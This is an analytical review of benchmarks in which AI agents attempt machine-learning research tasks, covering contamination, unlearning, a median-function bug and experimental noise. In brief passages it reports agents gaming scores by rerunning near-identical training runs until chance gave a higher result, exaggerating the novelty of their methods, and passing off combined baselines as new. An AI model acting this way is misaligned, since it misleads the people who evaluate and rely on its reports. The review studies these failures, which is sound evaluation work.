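Zhang and colleagues think online solutions helped agents with rainfall prediction. These solutions include variants of U-Net, a network that turns one image into another. U-Net shrinks the input in stages to pick up large-scale patterns, then expands it back to full size, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the expanding ones. Its inventors used it to outline structures in medical images. A rain map is also an image computed from other images, so an agent can reuse the design with few changes.

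This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues offered it after seeing the scores, and they did not measure how easy solutions to the other six tasks were to find. They had a human idea for every task, so somebody had also described a good approach to few-shot learning and action localisation, where agents achieved almost nothing. The rainfall task may differ because working code for a suitable network is so common. Competition winners usually have to submit a report on their method, but they may never release their code.

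The recipe also wasn't enough for agents to match the top human solution, because more than half of that solution's advantage came from something that even the best agent's program lacked.

### Does familiarity with a competition help?

If known solutions help agents, a model might do best on competitions whose winning solutions were in its training data. This could affect results on MLE-bench because its competitions are public. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model (the model before its training as an assistant) could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's Titanic passenger data when given the first few. The Titanic contest is not in MLE-bench, but the finding shows that models can memorise Kaggle data.

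They tested for an effect on GPT-4o's scores in two ways. First, they measured how familiar its base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners explaining their approach. For a text of n tokens:

familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. A model that had memorised a post word for word would give nearly every token a probability close to 1. This familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score, measured on a scale from Kaggle's sample submission to the gold medal threshold.

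Second, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand. They removed each competition's name and every mention of Kaggle but kept the information needed to do the task. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recognising a competition and recalling its solution, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Given standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the disguise could have lowered the medal rate by up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original rate. The familiarity measure is also imperfect, because a model can predict a post well simply because its prose is ordinary. A plagiarism check on the medal-winning programs found no copying, but it would not detect an agent that borrowed a winner's strategy and wrote its own code. The results are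 also for a 2024 model, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later ones.

More importantly for predicting success, neither test measures whether a known solution exists. An agent that reads a disguised description of an image contest can still see that it has to classify images and apply the standard method of adapting an already trained network, even if it has never read anything about that contest. Chan and colleagues also report that agents scored well on competitions that well-known approaches can solve, though they did not label the competitions in advance and test this numerically.

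### Tasks with the answer removed

A more direct test is to give agents a problem that people have solved and hide the solution. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this in *ResearchGym* with five papers that received special recognition at machine learning and language conferences in 2025. They cut 1,387 candidates to 90 with a language model and simple filters, then chose the five by hand.

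For each paper, the researchers kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the earlier baseline methods, but removed the new method. They then put the new method back and reproduced the published scores to check that the task was solvable. Agents could search the web and the research literature up to October 2024, so they could use any older method, but the researchers blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers.

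The main agent used GPT-5 and had three runs of up to 12 hours on each task. The table shows one of the main measures for each task, and higher is always better.

| Task | Strongest baseline | Withheld human method | Agent's best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series explanation | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Matching images to text | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 |
| Continual learning | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 |
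| Materials science text | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline on its task's main sub-task, and that run also beat the human solution. Its task was time-series explanation, which means identifying which points in a series led a model to its prediction. The score measures how much the prediction changes when those points are removed.

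The run succeeded on only one of the task's two versions of the measure. On the second, it scored 0.525, below both the baseline's 0.573 and the human method's 0.602. Compared with the baseline, the agent gained 31.5% on the first version and lost 8.4% on the second. The published improvement of 11.5% is the average of these two changes.

The task may also have been closer to a known solution than the other tasks were. The withheld method is a variant of integrated gradients, a common technique for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the agents' ideas across runs and found that four of the five methods for this task were also variants of integrated gradients.

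In continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, choosing the right family of methods was not enough. The human method and the agents' methods all used LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to an existing network. More than 20 agent runs combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights, under various names. The main agent's best run was still six points below the baseline.

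A lack of new ideas alone doesn't explain most of the failures. On the materials science task, the agent's best score was about half that of a baseline whose code it already had, so it would have done better by running that code correctly. Three of the 15 runs produced no valid score on the main sub-task, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks. Giving each task's best run another 12 hours and $10 of model use did not improve the results.

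Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex also failed to beat the baselines, although both came within about one percent on continual learning. All these models are from 2025. The main agent had only 15 runs, so its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 30%.

### A training method the agents had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test of newer models, run by the research group Epoch AI with much more computing power. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique developed by humans.

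SDPO comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts a problem and learns only whether it succeeded, which gives little indication of which part to change. SDPO uses more detailed feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed:

1. The model attempts the problem and receives the feedback.
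2. With the feedback in view, the same model recalculates how likely it would be to write each token of its attempt.
3. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

The second step requires no new attempt, and it identifies the particular tokens that the model would now write differently.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Under generous scoring, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for time lowered this to 15%. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's result at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Epoch AI excluded those gains.

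Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from recalling earlier methods. Owen and Bye found that both agents' write-ups exaggerated how new their techniques were.

Two models released later had probably seen the paper during training, and both did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human result. Both models were also generally stronger, so their higher scores cannot be attributed to knowledge of SDPO alone. Comparing the same model with and without the paper is a cleaner test. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 with the paper's text, and it still fell short of the published result.

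Both this experiment and *ResearchGym* set a demanding standard, because they compare agents with human research that worked. Many researchers try to invent training methods and never publish a successful one. Agents rarely rediscovered a good method on demand in these experiments, but a typical researcher given the same task and time limit might also fail. Neither experiment tested this.

### Inventing and tuning

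Agents in MLS-Bench fall short of the human reference, possibly because their instructions call for a new method when adjusting an old one would work better.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with two versions of the prompt. One asked for scientific innovation, and the other asked for engineering optimisation, which allowed the agent to adjust settings and polish existing techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with both. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did better when asked to optimise, especially after several rounds of work. The demand for a new method was therefore part of what made the task hard for these weaker agents.

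Next, they examined whether agents' scores depended on which human methods their code resembled. They split each program into short fragments and measured its similarity to each baseline as the number of fragments the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. They then calculated an average of the baselines' scores, giving more weight to the ones that the agent's code resembled most:

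q = (s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here, s is the similarity of the agent's code to a baseline, and β is that baseline's score. Suppose two baselines score 20 and 45, and the agent's code has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Then q is (4 + 27) ÷ 0.8, or about 39. If agents mostly rework what they are shown, those with a high q should also score well.

The relationship was positive for all five models and statistically significant for the three weaker ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to imitate strong baselines than to explore.

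The evidence for imitation is inconclusive, however, because q also depends on the task. If the two baselines scored 40 and 45, q would be between 40 and 45 whatever the agent wrote. Agents may also find it easier to get near the best score when several different methods already come close to it. Dividing both quantities by the best baseline's score, as Lyu and colleagues did, does not remove this dependence on the task, but comparing several runs on the same task would.

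The expert reviewers who read the submissions reached a similar conclusion. Agents usually combined parts of the supplied baselines and presented the combination as new. They rarely added original components and seldom explained why those components should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to overstate their novelty. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the higher average score, tended toward careful tuning and wrote the cleanest code.

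### Are ideas the bottleneck?

If agents fail on new problems because they lack good ideas, giving them a good idea should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this in MLRC-Bench, and the results depended on the measure. GPT-4o's average gap closed was 5.4 alone and 3.5 with a human idea. But human ideas made it more likely to close 5% or more of the gap at least once over repeated runs, and they raised this chance more than AI-generated ideas did.

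Two tasks explain most of the apparent contradiction. With a human idea, GPT-4o's score fell from 47.5 to 12.3 on rainfall and rose from −18.0 to 6.8 on unlearning. No other task changed by more than three points. The average fell because the drop on rainfall was larger than the gain on unlearning. Rainfall still counted as a success because 12.3 is above the 5% threshold. Unlearning changed from a failure to a success, which raised the number of tasks with at least one success from two to three.

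The human idea may have helped GPT-4o on unlearning, where it had no good approach of its own, and may have led it away from a standard network on rainfall. But each score is the best of only eight runs, so chance could account for some of these changes. On the other four tasks, GPT-4o failed both alone and with the human idea, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle there.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent a short description of the withheld method's main idea, without code or settings. The figures below are percentages of the human method's score, not of the gap between the baseline and that score, so a strong baseline can already be close to 100%.

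| Task | Average unaided run | Best unaided run | Run with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 40.3 | 94.3 | 88.5 |
| Materials science text | 16.5 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| Matching images to text | 62.6 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
| Time-series explanation | 63.5 | 107.2 | No valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 34.3 | 2.1 |

They conclude that execution is a bigger bottleneck than ideas, because the agent stayed below the baselines even when it knew what to try. In the reinforcement learning run, for example, the idea was to train a generator that produces extra practice data for the learner. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and the store of extra data was empty at every check.

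The same table gives some support to the opposite view. The agent appears to have had only one run with the idea on each task, so comparing that run with the best of three unaided runs is unfair. The agent with the idea beat the average unaided run on three of the five tasks, and by a large margin on materials science text. Some of that margin comes from unaided runs that produced no valid score. The idea may have helped the agent get started without making it good enough to beat the baseline.

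General background knowledge seems to help less than a specific idea. In separate tests, Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search, detailed explanations from the baseline papers, or relevant theory from textbooks. The gains were generally modest, and agents improved by a similar amount when they continued revising their work without the extra material. Stronger models benefited more from the material. The modest gains fit Epoch AI's finding that Fable 5 could not match SDPO's result even when it had the paper.

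### Newer agents and open problems

The strongest evidence that agents no longer depend on human ideas comes from research on making language models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. They collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours from 28 experienced safety researchers. They compared 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

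Ideas may still have mattered, because every agent began with a survey of published methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison only tests who sets the direction. The agents could also search the web before each new proposal, so they could draw on many known solutions to related problems. When agents had to reject their less original proposals, performance sometimes improved, and a language model's novelty score for the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking.

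In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

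Agents have also outperformed human researchers on a problem that the field regards as open. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents were scored on the share of the performance gap recovered, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as one trained on correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents working in parallel improved on a baseline that people had already tuned. Agents can therefore make progress on a problem that has no accepted solution, at least when they can test many proposals against a clear score.

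Beating the best human result does not always require a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI system that made a GPU program used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the problem said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was "executed better". By contrast, Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, came from original research. It was a human contribution to a public contest for training a small language model quickly, and it cut training time by 21%. A benchmark that records only the final score would not show whether an agent's improvement came from better execution or original research.

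Research questions without an agreed score are harder to judge. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

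## Conflicting objectives and misleading development scores

An agent that starts with a working baseline can always submit it unchanged, so a score below the baseline needs explaining. One possible cause is conflicting objectives, where a change that improves one makes another worse. Another is a development score that rises while the hidden test score falls. Machine unlearning has both problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 on it, the worst result in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

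### What an unlearning method has to do

The task comes from a Kaggle competition that ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. Its organisers describe it in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). A network has learned to predict people's age group from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. Their photographs, about 2% of the training data, make up the forget set. The rest is the retain set.

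The sure way to comply is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but this takes a lot of computation. An unlearning method instead alters the existing model and takes at most about a fifth as long. It succeeds if nobody can tell the altered model from a retrained one.

An unlearned model should therefore classify the forgotten faces about as accurately as a model retrained without them. The retrained model still puts 85.6% of them in the right age group because it has learned from other people's faces. The competition's baseline, which trains the original model for one more pass over the retain set, gets 93.6% right, so the forgotten faces still influence it too much. A method that lowered accuracy to 20% would also fail, because its model would be easy to tell from a retrained one.

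### How the score combines forgetting and accuracy

To score a method, the organisers ran it 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. They then tried many simple rules for guessing from that confidence whether a model was unlearned or retrained.

A rule can make two kinds of error. Let a be the share of unlearned models it mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones. The photograph's ε measures how well the most successful rule separates the two groups:

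ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) ÷ b) and ln((1 − δ − b) ÷ a)

Here δ is a small constant. When δ is zero, a rule with error rates of 10% and 20% gives an ε of 2.08, and one with error rates of 30% and 40% gives 0.69. A smaller ε means better forgetting.

Each photograph then earns 2 ÷ 2ⁿ points, where n is ε divided by 0.5 and rounded down. The first example earns 0.125 points and the second earns 1. The average over all forgotten photographs is the forgetting quality, F. The final score also takes accuracy into account:

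score = F × (accuracy on the retain set ÷ a retrained model's) × (accuracy on the test set ÷ a retrained model's)

Because the three parts are multiplied, a method can't make up for a large loss of accuracy by forgetting slightly better. A method with an F of 0.10 and 70% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets would score 0.049, below the baseline's 0.061. One leading entry reset 99% of the network's weights. It had the best forgetting quality of the methods Triantafillou and colleagues compared, but it also had the largest penalty for reduced accuracy.

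The top human score was only 0.098, although a model that no rule could distinguish from a retrained one would score at least 1.

### Claude's solution and the human winners

Claude's program, which Zhang and colleagues reprint, has two stages:

1. It passes over the forget set twice, changing the weights in the direction that raises the model's error. This is called gradient ascent.
2. It trains the model on the retain set for five passes in the ordinary way, to restore its accuracy.

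Zhang and colleagues suggest that separating the stages kept the method from balancing its two goals. They think a method that pursued both goals in every update might have done better.

Which goal suffered can't be determined from Claude's score of about 0.025. Accuracy on each set could have fallen to about 64% of the baseline's while forgetting quality stayed at the baseline's level, but if accuracy didn't fall, forgetting quality must have dropped by more than half.

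The human results count against the idea that separate stages were the problem. Most of the top entries also erased first and repaired afterwards, as these four did:

| Entry | How it erases | How it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan (first place) | Pushes predictions for forgotten faces towards equal odds for every age group, then contrasts those faces with retained ones for eight passes | Trains on the retain set after each of the eight passes |
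| Kookmin | Resets the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients | Trains on the retain set, changing the other convolutional weights more slowly |
| Seif | Adds random noise to the convolutional weights | Trains on the retain set for four passes, giving more weight to the commonest age group |
| Sebastian | Resets the 99% of weights that are smallest | Trains on the retain set while keeping the model about as uncertain as the original |

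Fanchuan's method alternates between the two goals, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues recommend. The other three erase before the main repair, as Claude's program does, but none of the four simply raises the ordinary classification error on the forget set.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tested two existing joint methods, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. They tuned both to the competition's own score, but several of the top entries still beat them. NegGrad+ worked best with 99.999% of the weight on the retain set, the highest of the three values they tried, which left almost no gradient ascent. This suggests that the ascent may be a bigger problem than the order of the stages.

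A joint version of Claude's program might still have beaten the original's score of 0.025, which is easy to beat. But the competition gives little reason to think that the original scored poorly because it lacked joint optimisation.

### Practising on objects, testing on faces

Agents in this task develop their methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, but the test uses faces. The starting kit for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge also used CIFAR-10 for practice, and the challenge's *unlearning CIFAR10.ipynb* warns entrants that the real scoring will use a different method and a private set of faces.

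The two problems differ in several ways:

| | CIFAR-10 practice problem | Face problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training images to forget | 10% | About 2% |
| Forgotten classes | Not restricted to two classes by design | Two of the ten age groups, mostly one |
| Learning rate used to train the original model | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Scoring | One simple attack on one model | Many attacks on 512 models |

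The practice problem also makes unlearning look easy. The notebook's attack, which predicts whether an image was used in training, is right 57.9% of the time on the original model, 51.2% after ordinary training on the retain set and 50.2% on a retrained model. Ordinary training on the retain set therefore comes within one percentage point of retraining, but on faces the same general approach is the weak baseline.

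The differences suggest another explanation for Claude's result. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and Claude's repair stage uses a rate of 0.01. That is a tenth of the rate used to train the notebook's CIFAR-10 model, but 100 times the rate used to train the face model and ten times the rate in the face baseline. A repair that changes the CIFAR-10 model only slightly could therefore seriously damage the face model.

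The erasing stage would change in the opposite direction. At 128 images per update, one pass over the forget set takes about 40 updates on CIFAR-10 but only about four on faces, where the set has roughly 500 images. If the benchmark uses the notebook's CIFAR-10 model and batch size, the program erased much more and repaired much more gently in Claude's CIFAR-10 tests than it did on faces. Running each stage alone on the face model would show which one caused the loss.

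Zhang and colleagues' grades confirm that the development score misled the agent. They rate Claude's best unlearning run as "overfitting", meaning that its method beat the baseline in development but lost to it in the test. Claude's best test result was −94.7, so a method that beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 lost to it by at least that much on faces. GPT-4o, which scored −18.0, received the same grade. The label is slightly misleading, because a method can fail this way simply because the test dataset is different, without being tuned too closely to the first.

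The human entrants had better feedback than the agents. They couldn't see the face data, but a public leaderboard scored their entries on it using the real measure, and the organisers used a fresh split of the data for the final ranking. The gap-closed figure therefore compares agents that practised on objects with people who got feedback on faces.

Human methods don't always transfer well either. Triantafillou and colleagues applied the top entries to a dataset of handwritten characters that they had matched in size to the face data. Some beat the older methods after light tuning, but others did not. They found no good settings for Fanchuan's winning method among those they tried.

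Still, agents can succeed despite the mismatch. The other five configurations in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also used CIFAR-10 for development, and all five beat the baseline on faces.

### How often the development score misled agents

Fourteen of the 49 results in the benchmark are below the baseline. The same grades show how many of them came from configurations that had been ahead of it in development:

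| Task | Results below the baseline | Ahead of the baseline in development |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 2 | 2 |
| Action localisation | 1 | 1 |
| Few-shot learning | 7 | 1 |
| Model merging | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

A misleading development score can explain at most four of the 14 cases. In the other ten, none of the eight runs beat the baseline even in development, so the agents had accurate evidence that their methods were worse and submitted them anyway. All ten cases are in model merging and few-shot learning.

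### Merging two models with a median

Model merging has conflicting objectives because a single set of weights must preserve the skills of several specialised models. The benchmark's version merges two models, and the baseline takes the mean of each pair of weights. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the mean with the median and scored −1.0.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the median is more variable than the mean, especially when there are few models. This can't explain the result, because the ordinary median of two numbers is their mean. For normally distributed values, the median's variance is about 35% higher than the mean's with three models and about 57% higher with very many.

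The actual cause is in the code, which calls a function from the PyTorch software library. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.median*, when there is an even number of values, the function returns the lower of the two middle ones. With two models, it returns the smaller weight of each pair:

result = (w₁ + w₂) ÷ 2 − |w₁ − w₂| ÷ 2

For weights of 0.30 and 0.10, the program returns 0.10 instead of the mean, 0.20. For −0.30 and −0.10, it returns −0.30 instead of −0.20. Every weight on which the models disagree ends up too low, so the errors don't cancel out. PyTorch recommends torch.quantile for computing the usual median, and here that function would have reproduced the baseline exactly.

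It is less certain that this mistake lowered the score. Three other configurations also scored −1.0, and it would be surprising if they had all used the same faulty median. The results on this task take only three values, which fit a simple pattern if the baseline scored 0.4933 and the other test scores were rounded to two decimal places:

| Rounded score | Change from 0.4933 | Gap closed | Who scored it |
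|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.7% | −1.0 | o3-mini, Llama, and GPT-4o with either kind of idea |
| 0.50 | +1.4% | 2.0 | GPT-4o alone |
| 0.51 | +3.4% | 5.0 | Gemini and Claude |
| 0.83 | +68.2% | 100 | Top human |

These values reproduce every published figure for the task. If the pattern is real, a method that exactly matched the baseline would also be recorded as −1.0, because its score would be rounded down to 0.49. The development results are weak evidence that the faulty median was worse than the baseline, since o3-mini never beat the baseline there either. But the test result alone isn't enough to distinguish a small loss from rounding.

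### Six identical scores in few-shot learning

The few-shot task uses ten image datasets from fields such as healthcare, ecology and manufacturing. Five are for training and five for testing, so the agent's program has to build classifiers for kinds of image it did not train on. The score is the average accuracy across categories, adjusted for what random guessing would achieve.

Changing the datasets creates a risk like the one in unlearning. A program could, for example, get better at telling insects apart but worse at finding faults in metal, and the development score might show only the improvement. This may have happened to Gemini, which beat the baseline in development but scored −1.1 on the test.

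It doesn't explain the other six configurations, which never beat the baseline in development. All six scored −4.9, or 14.9% below the baseline. They cover four models, with and without suggested ideas, and each score is the best of eight runs. Six independently written methods would be very unlikely to match so closely. Zhang and colleagues publish additional results for each task but do not explain why the scores match.

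The six programs the agents submitted did more than guess, and worked almost as well as the baseline. If the adjusted score is zero for random guessing, a program that only guessed would score 100% below the baseline, or −33 on the gap-closed scale.

The agents that scored −4.9 may all have run the same supplied code, as agents often did when a developer rebuilt Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. But a rerun of the baseline should score close to 0 unless the recorded baseline figure is higher than the code normally achieves. In that case, Gemini's −1.1 would be an improvement on the code's normal performance. GPT-4o scored −2.9 in the rebuilt version, so it does not always get −4.9, but the developer had also changed some of the software. Running the unmodified baseline several times would test this explanation.

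### Do newer agents avoid these errors?

There is little direct evidence on how well newer agents handle unlearning. MLS-Bench includes it, but Lyu and colleagues report it only as part of an average for trustworthy learning.

Their design protects agents against some of the mistakes that Claude made. The agent is shown strong human methods, so it doesn't have to begin with plain gradient ascent. It is also scored in several settings, so a learning rate that suits only one dataset is more likely to be noticed during development, as long as the agent can test a setting where that rate fails.

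The closest recent evidence on conflicting objectives comes from Garikaparthi and colleagues' continual learning task, where Claude Code and Codex came within about one percent of the strongest baseline. So agents from late 2025 could avoid a collapse like Claude's on a similar problem, but they still didn't improve on the starting point.

Newer models are better programmers, so they may be less likely to misuse a median function. Better programming helps less when the development score comes from the wrong dataset, because code that runs perfectly can still produce a misleading score. An agent would have to notice the difference and look for other evidence, such as a test on a second dataset. Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of judgement is still a weakness in the agents they tested, which struggled to design experiments and to work out what the results implied beyond the cases they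 had tried.

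## Cost and noise of experiments

Agents improve their solutions mostly by trial and error, which works only if scores take little enough time and compute to allow many trials and are reliable enough to show which changes helped. Training a model involves chance, so even a development score from the right data can mislead an agent. The score may also take so long to produce that the agent sees only a handful in a whole run.

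### What a fixed budget buys

An agent with ten hours on one GPU can run 300 two-minute experiments but only five two-hour ones. A single crash in a two-hour experiment may waste a fifth of the agent's time.

Noise makes the shortage worse. Training depends on random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same program usually scores slightly differently with each seed. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation σ of one point, and a change to the program raises its true average by Δ = 0.5 points. If the agent runs the old and new programs n times each, the chance that the better one has the higher average is:

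chance of choosing correctly = Φ(Δ ÷ (σ × √(2 ÷ n)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Runs of each program | Chance of choosing correctly | Total time at two minutes per run | Total time at two hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 4 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 | 69% | 8 minutes | 8 hours |
| 5 | 79% | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 22 | 95% | 88 minutes | 88 hours |

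With two-hour experiments, the agent can spend nearly its whole budget on one real improvement and still have a 31% chance of rejecting it.

Experiments that use little compute carry a different risk, because an agent can try many changes and mistake a lucky score for an improvement. If it tries 300 useless changes once each, the highest score will be about 2.9 points too high on average, compared with about 1.2 points for five changes. The agent can catch the error by rerunning the top-scoring change, but it has to think of doing so.

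### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is especially noisy because the learner produces its own training data. A learner that happens to find a reward early can reinforce the actions that led to it, but one that doesn't may never learn the task.

MLGym has three such tasks. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Breakout is an arcade game, and in MetaMaze the learner searches a maze for a goal but sees only the squares around itself. The baseline for all three is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent submits networks trained with several fixed seeds, and the score is their average reward.

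Nathani and colleagues report these scores for their 2024 models, each the best from four runs:

| Model | Mountain Car | Breakout | MetaMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.8 | 48.8 | 15.7 |
| o1-preview | 96.3 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.5 | 71.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3 | 35.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18.7 | 58.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | −215.8 | No valid result | 7.8 |

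The models beat the baseline in 10 of these 15 cases, compared with 46 of 50 on MLGym's other tasks. Claude had the best result in MetaMaze but fell below the baseline in Breakout, where its best final submission scored 17.7.

In Mountain Car, the car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for the force it uses, so a score of 96.3 is close to the maximum. GPT-4o's score of −215.8 suggests that its car used a lot of force and rarely or never reached the top.

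Noise may not be the main cause of these failures. The reinforcement learning tasks have the most complicated code in MLGym, and agents took more actions on them than on any others. These tasks and the language modelling tasks also had the highest rates of failed and incomplete runs. When a program crashes, the agent can't learn from the run whether its idea was good, regardless of the random seed.

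*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, gives a clearer measure of the noise. In its version of Mountain Car, a training run either solves the task, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. The baseline failed with all ten seeds, while the evolved algorithm succeeded with eight and averaged −144.9. An earlier test of the same evolved algorithm used only three seeds, two of which happened to fail, and averaged −178.6.

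If an algorithm that succeeds 80% of the time is tested with three random seeds, there is about a 10% chance that it will fail on at least two of them. An agent that relies on three seeds could therefore discard a large improvement.

*RLDISCOVER* retested the winning algorithms on nine tasks. Seven scored slightly below the result that had led to their selection and two scored above it, so the original scores overstated performance only slightly in most cases. Automated search can make real progress in reinforcement learning, at least when someone retests the winners.

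In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues average the results of high-variance tasks over several seeds, so noise in the final scores is a less likely explanation for agents' low reinforcement learning scores. But each agent has only three tests, so it can't try many ideas.

### When agents repeat a measurement

An agent with a noisy score has to divide its budget between new ideas and repeat tests of promising ones. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured how five language models make this choice in a simulated search for better proteins. Each model could order 60 measurements, four at a time, and each measurement had a random error of about 7%. The model then chose one candidate as the best.

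The main test used an artificial landscape in which the starting candidate was worth 6.87 and the best possible one 8.76. A simple fixed rule spent 24% of its measurements on repeats and ended with a candidate worth 7.87 on average. All five models did worse, averaging between 7.62 and 7.76, but for different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats. They picked almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured too few good ones.
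- Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% on repeats. It found good candidates about as well as the simple rule did, then often chose the wrong one because of a single lucky reading.
- GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44% on repeats and lost mainly by exploring too little.

The agents that repeated measurements most often still spent at least half their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so caution about noise does not fully explain the repetition. They repeated less when given a list of untried candidates, so they seem to have run short of new things to try.

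Karim and Keon tested models without tools, and the experiments were protein measurements rather than training runs, so the results may not apply to agents doing machine learning research. An agent that can write code might keep better statistics. However, the agents in Epoch AI's experiment also repeated nearly identical training runs.

### Training language models

Language-model training takes a lot of compute, although MLGym's version of the task is small. Its baseline takes 20 minutes to train on two GPUs. An agent's run lasts about four hours on average, which is enough time for at most 12 training jobs of that length.

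*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a larger task. The agent receives a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in following instructions. It has ten hours on one GPU to train that model for a single target test, such as school mathematics or writing working code. It can search the web, but it gets no starter code or training data. The benchmark uses seven target tests and four base models, each with no more than about four billion parameters. The human reference for each model is the official assistant version released by the company that made it.

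In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer agents' results on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on it, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model and 44.8% for the official one, so it closed 79% of the gap between them.

The next table converts the scores on six of the targets to the percentage of the gap closed, where the untrained model is 0% and the official version is 100%.

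| Target | Opus 4.6, four base models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-4B | Opus 4.8, Qwen3-4B | Kimi K3, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (writing exact commands for software tools) | 89 | 111 | 56 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 61 | 90 | 80 | 39 |
| School mathematics | 31 | 88 | 50 | 91 |
| Health advice | 28 | 93 | 110 | 118 |
| Coding | 20 | 78 | 36 | 83 |
| Creative writing | 9 | 27 | 75 | 58 |

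On the seventh target, the mathematics competition AIME, the three newer agents scored between 15.0% and 18.9%, while the official model scored 26.7%.

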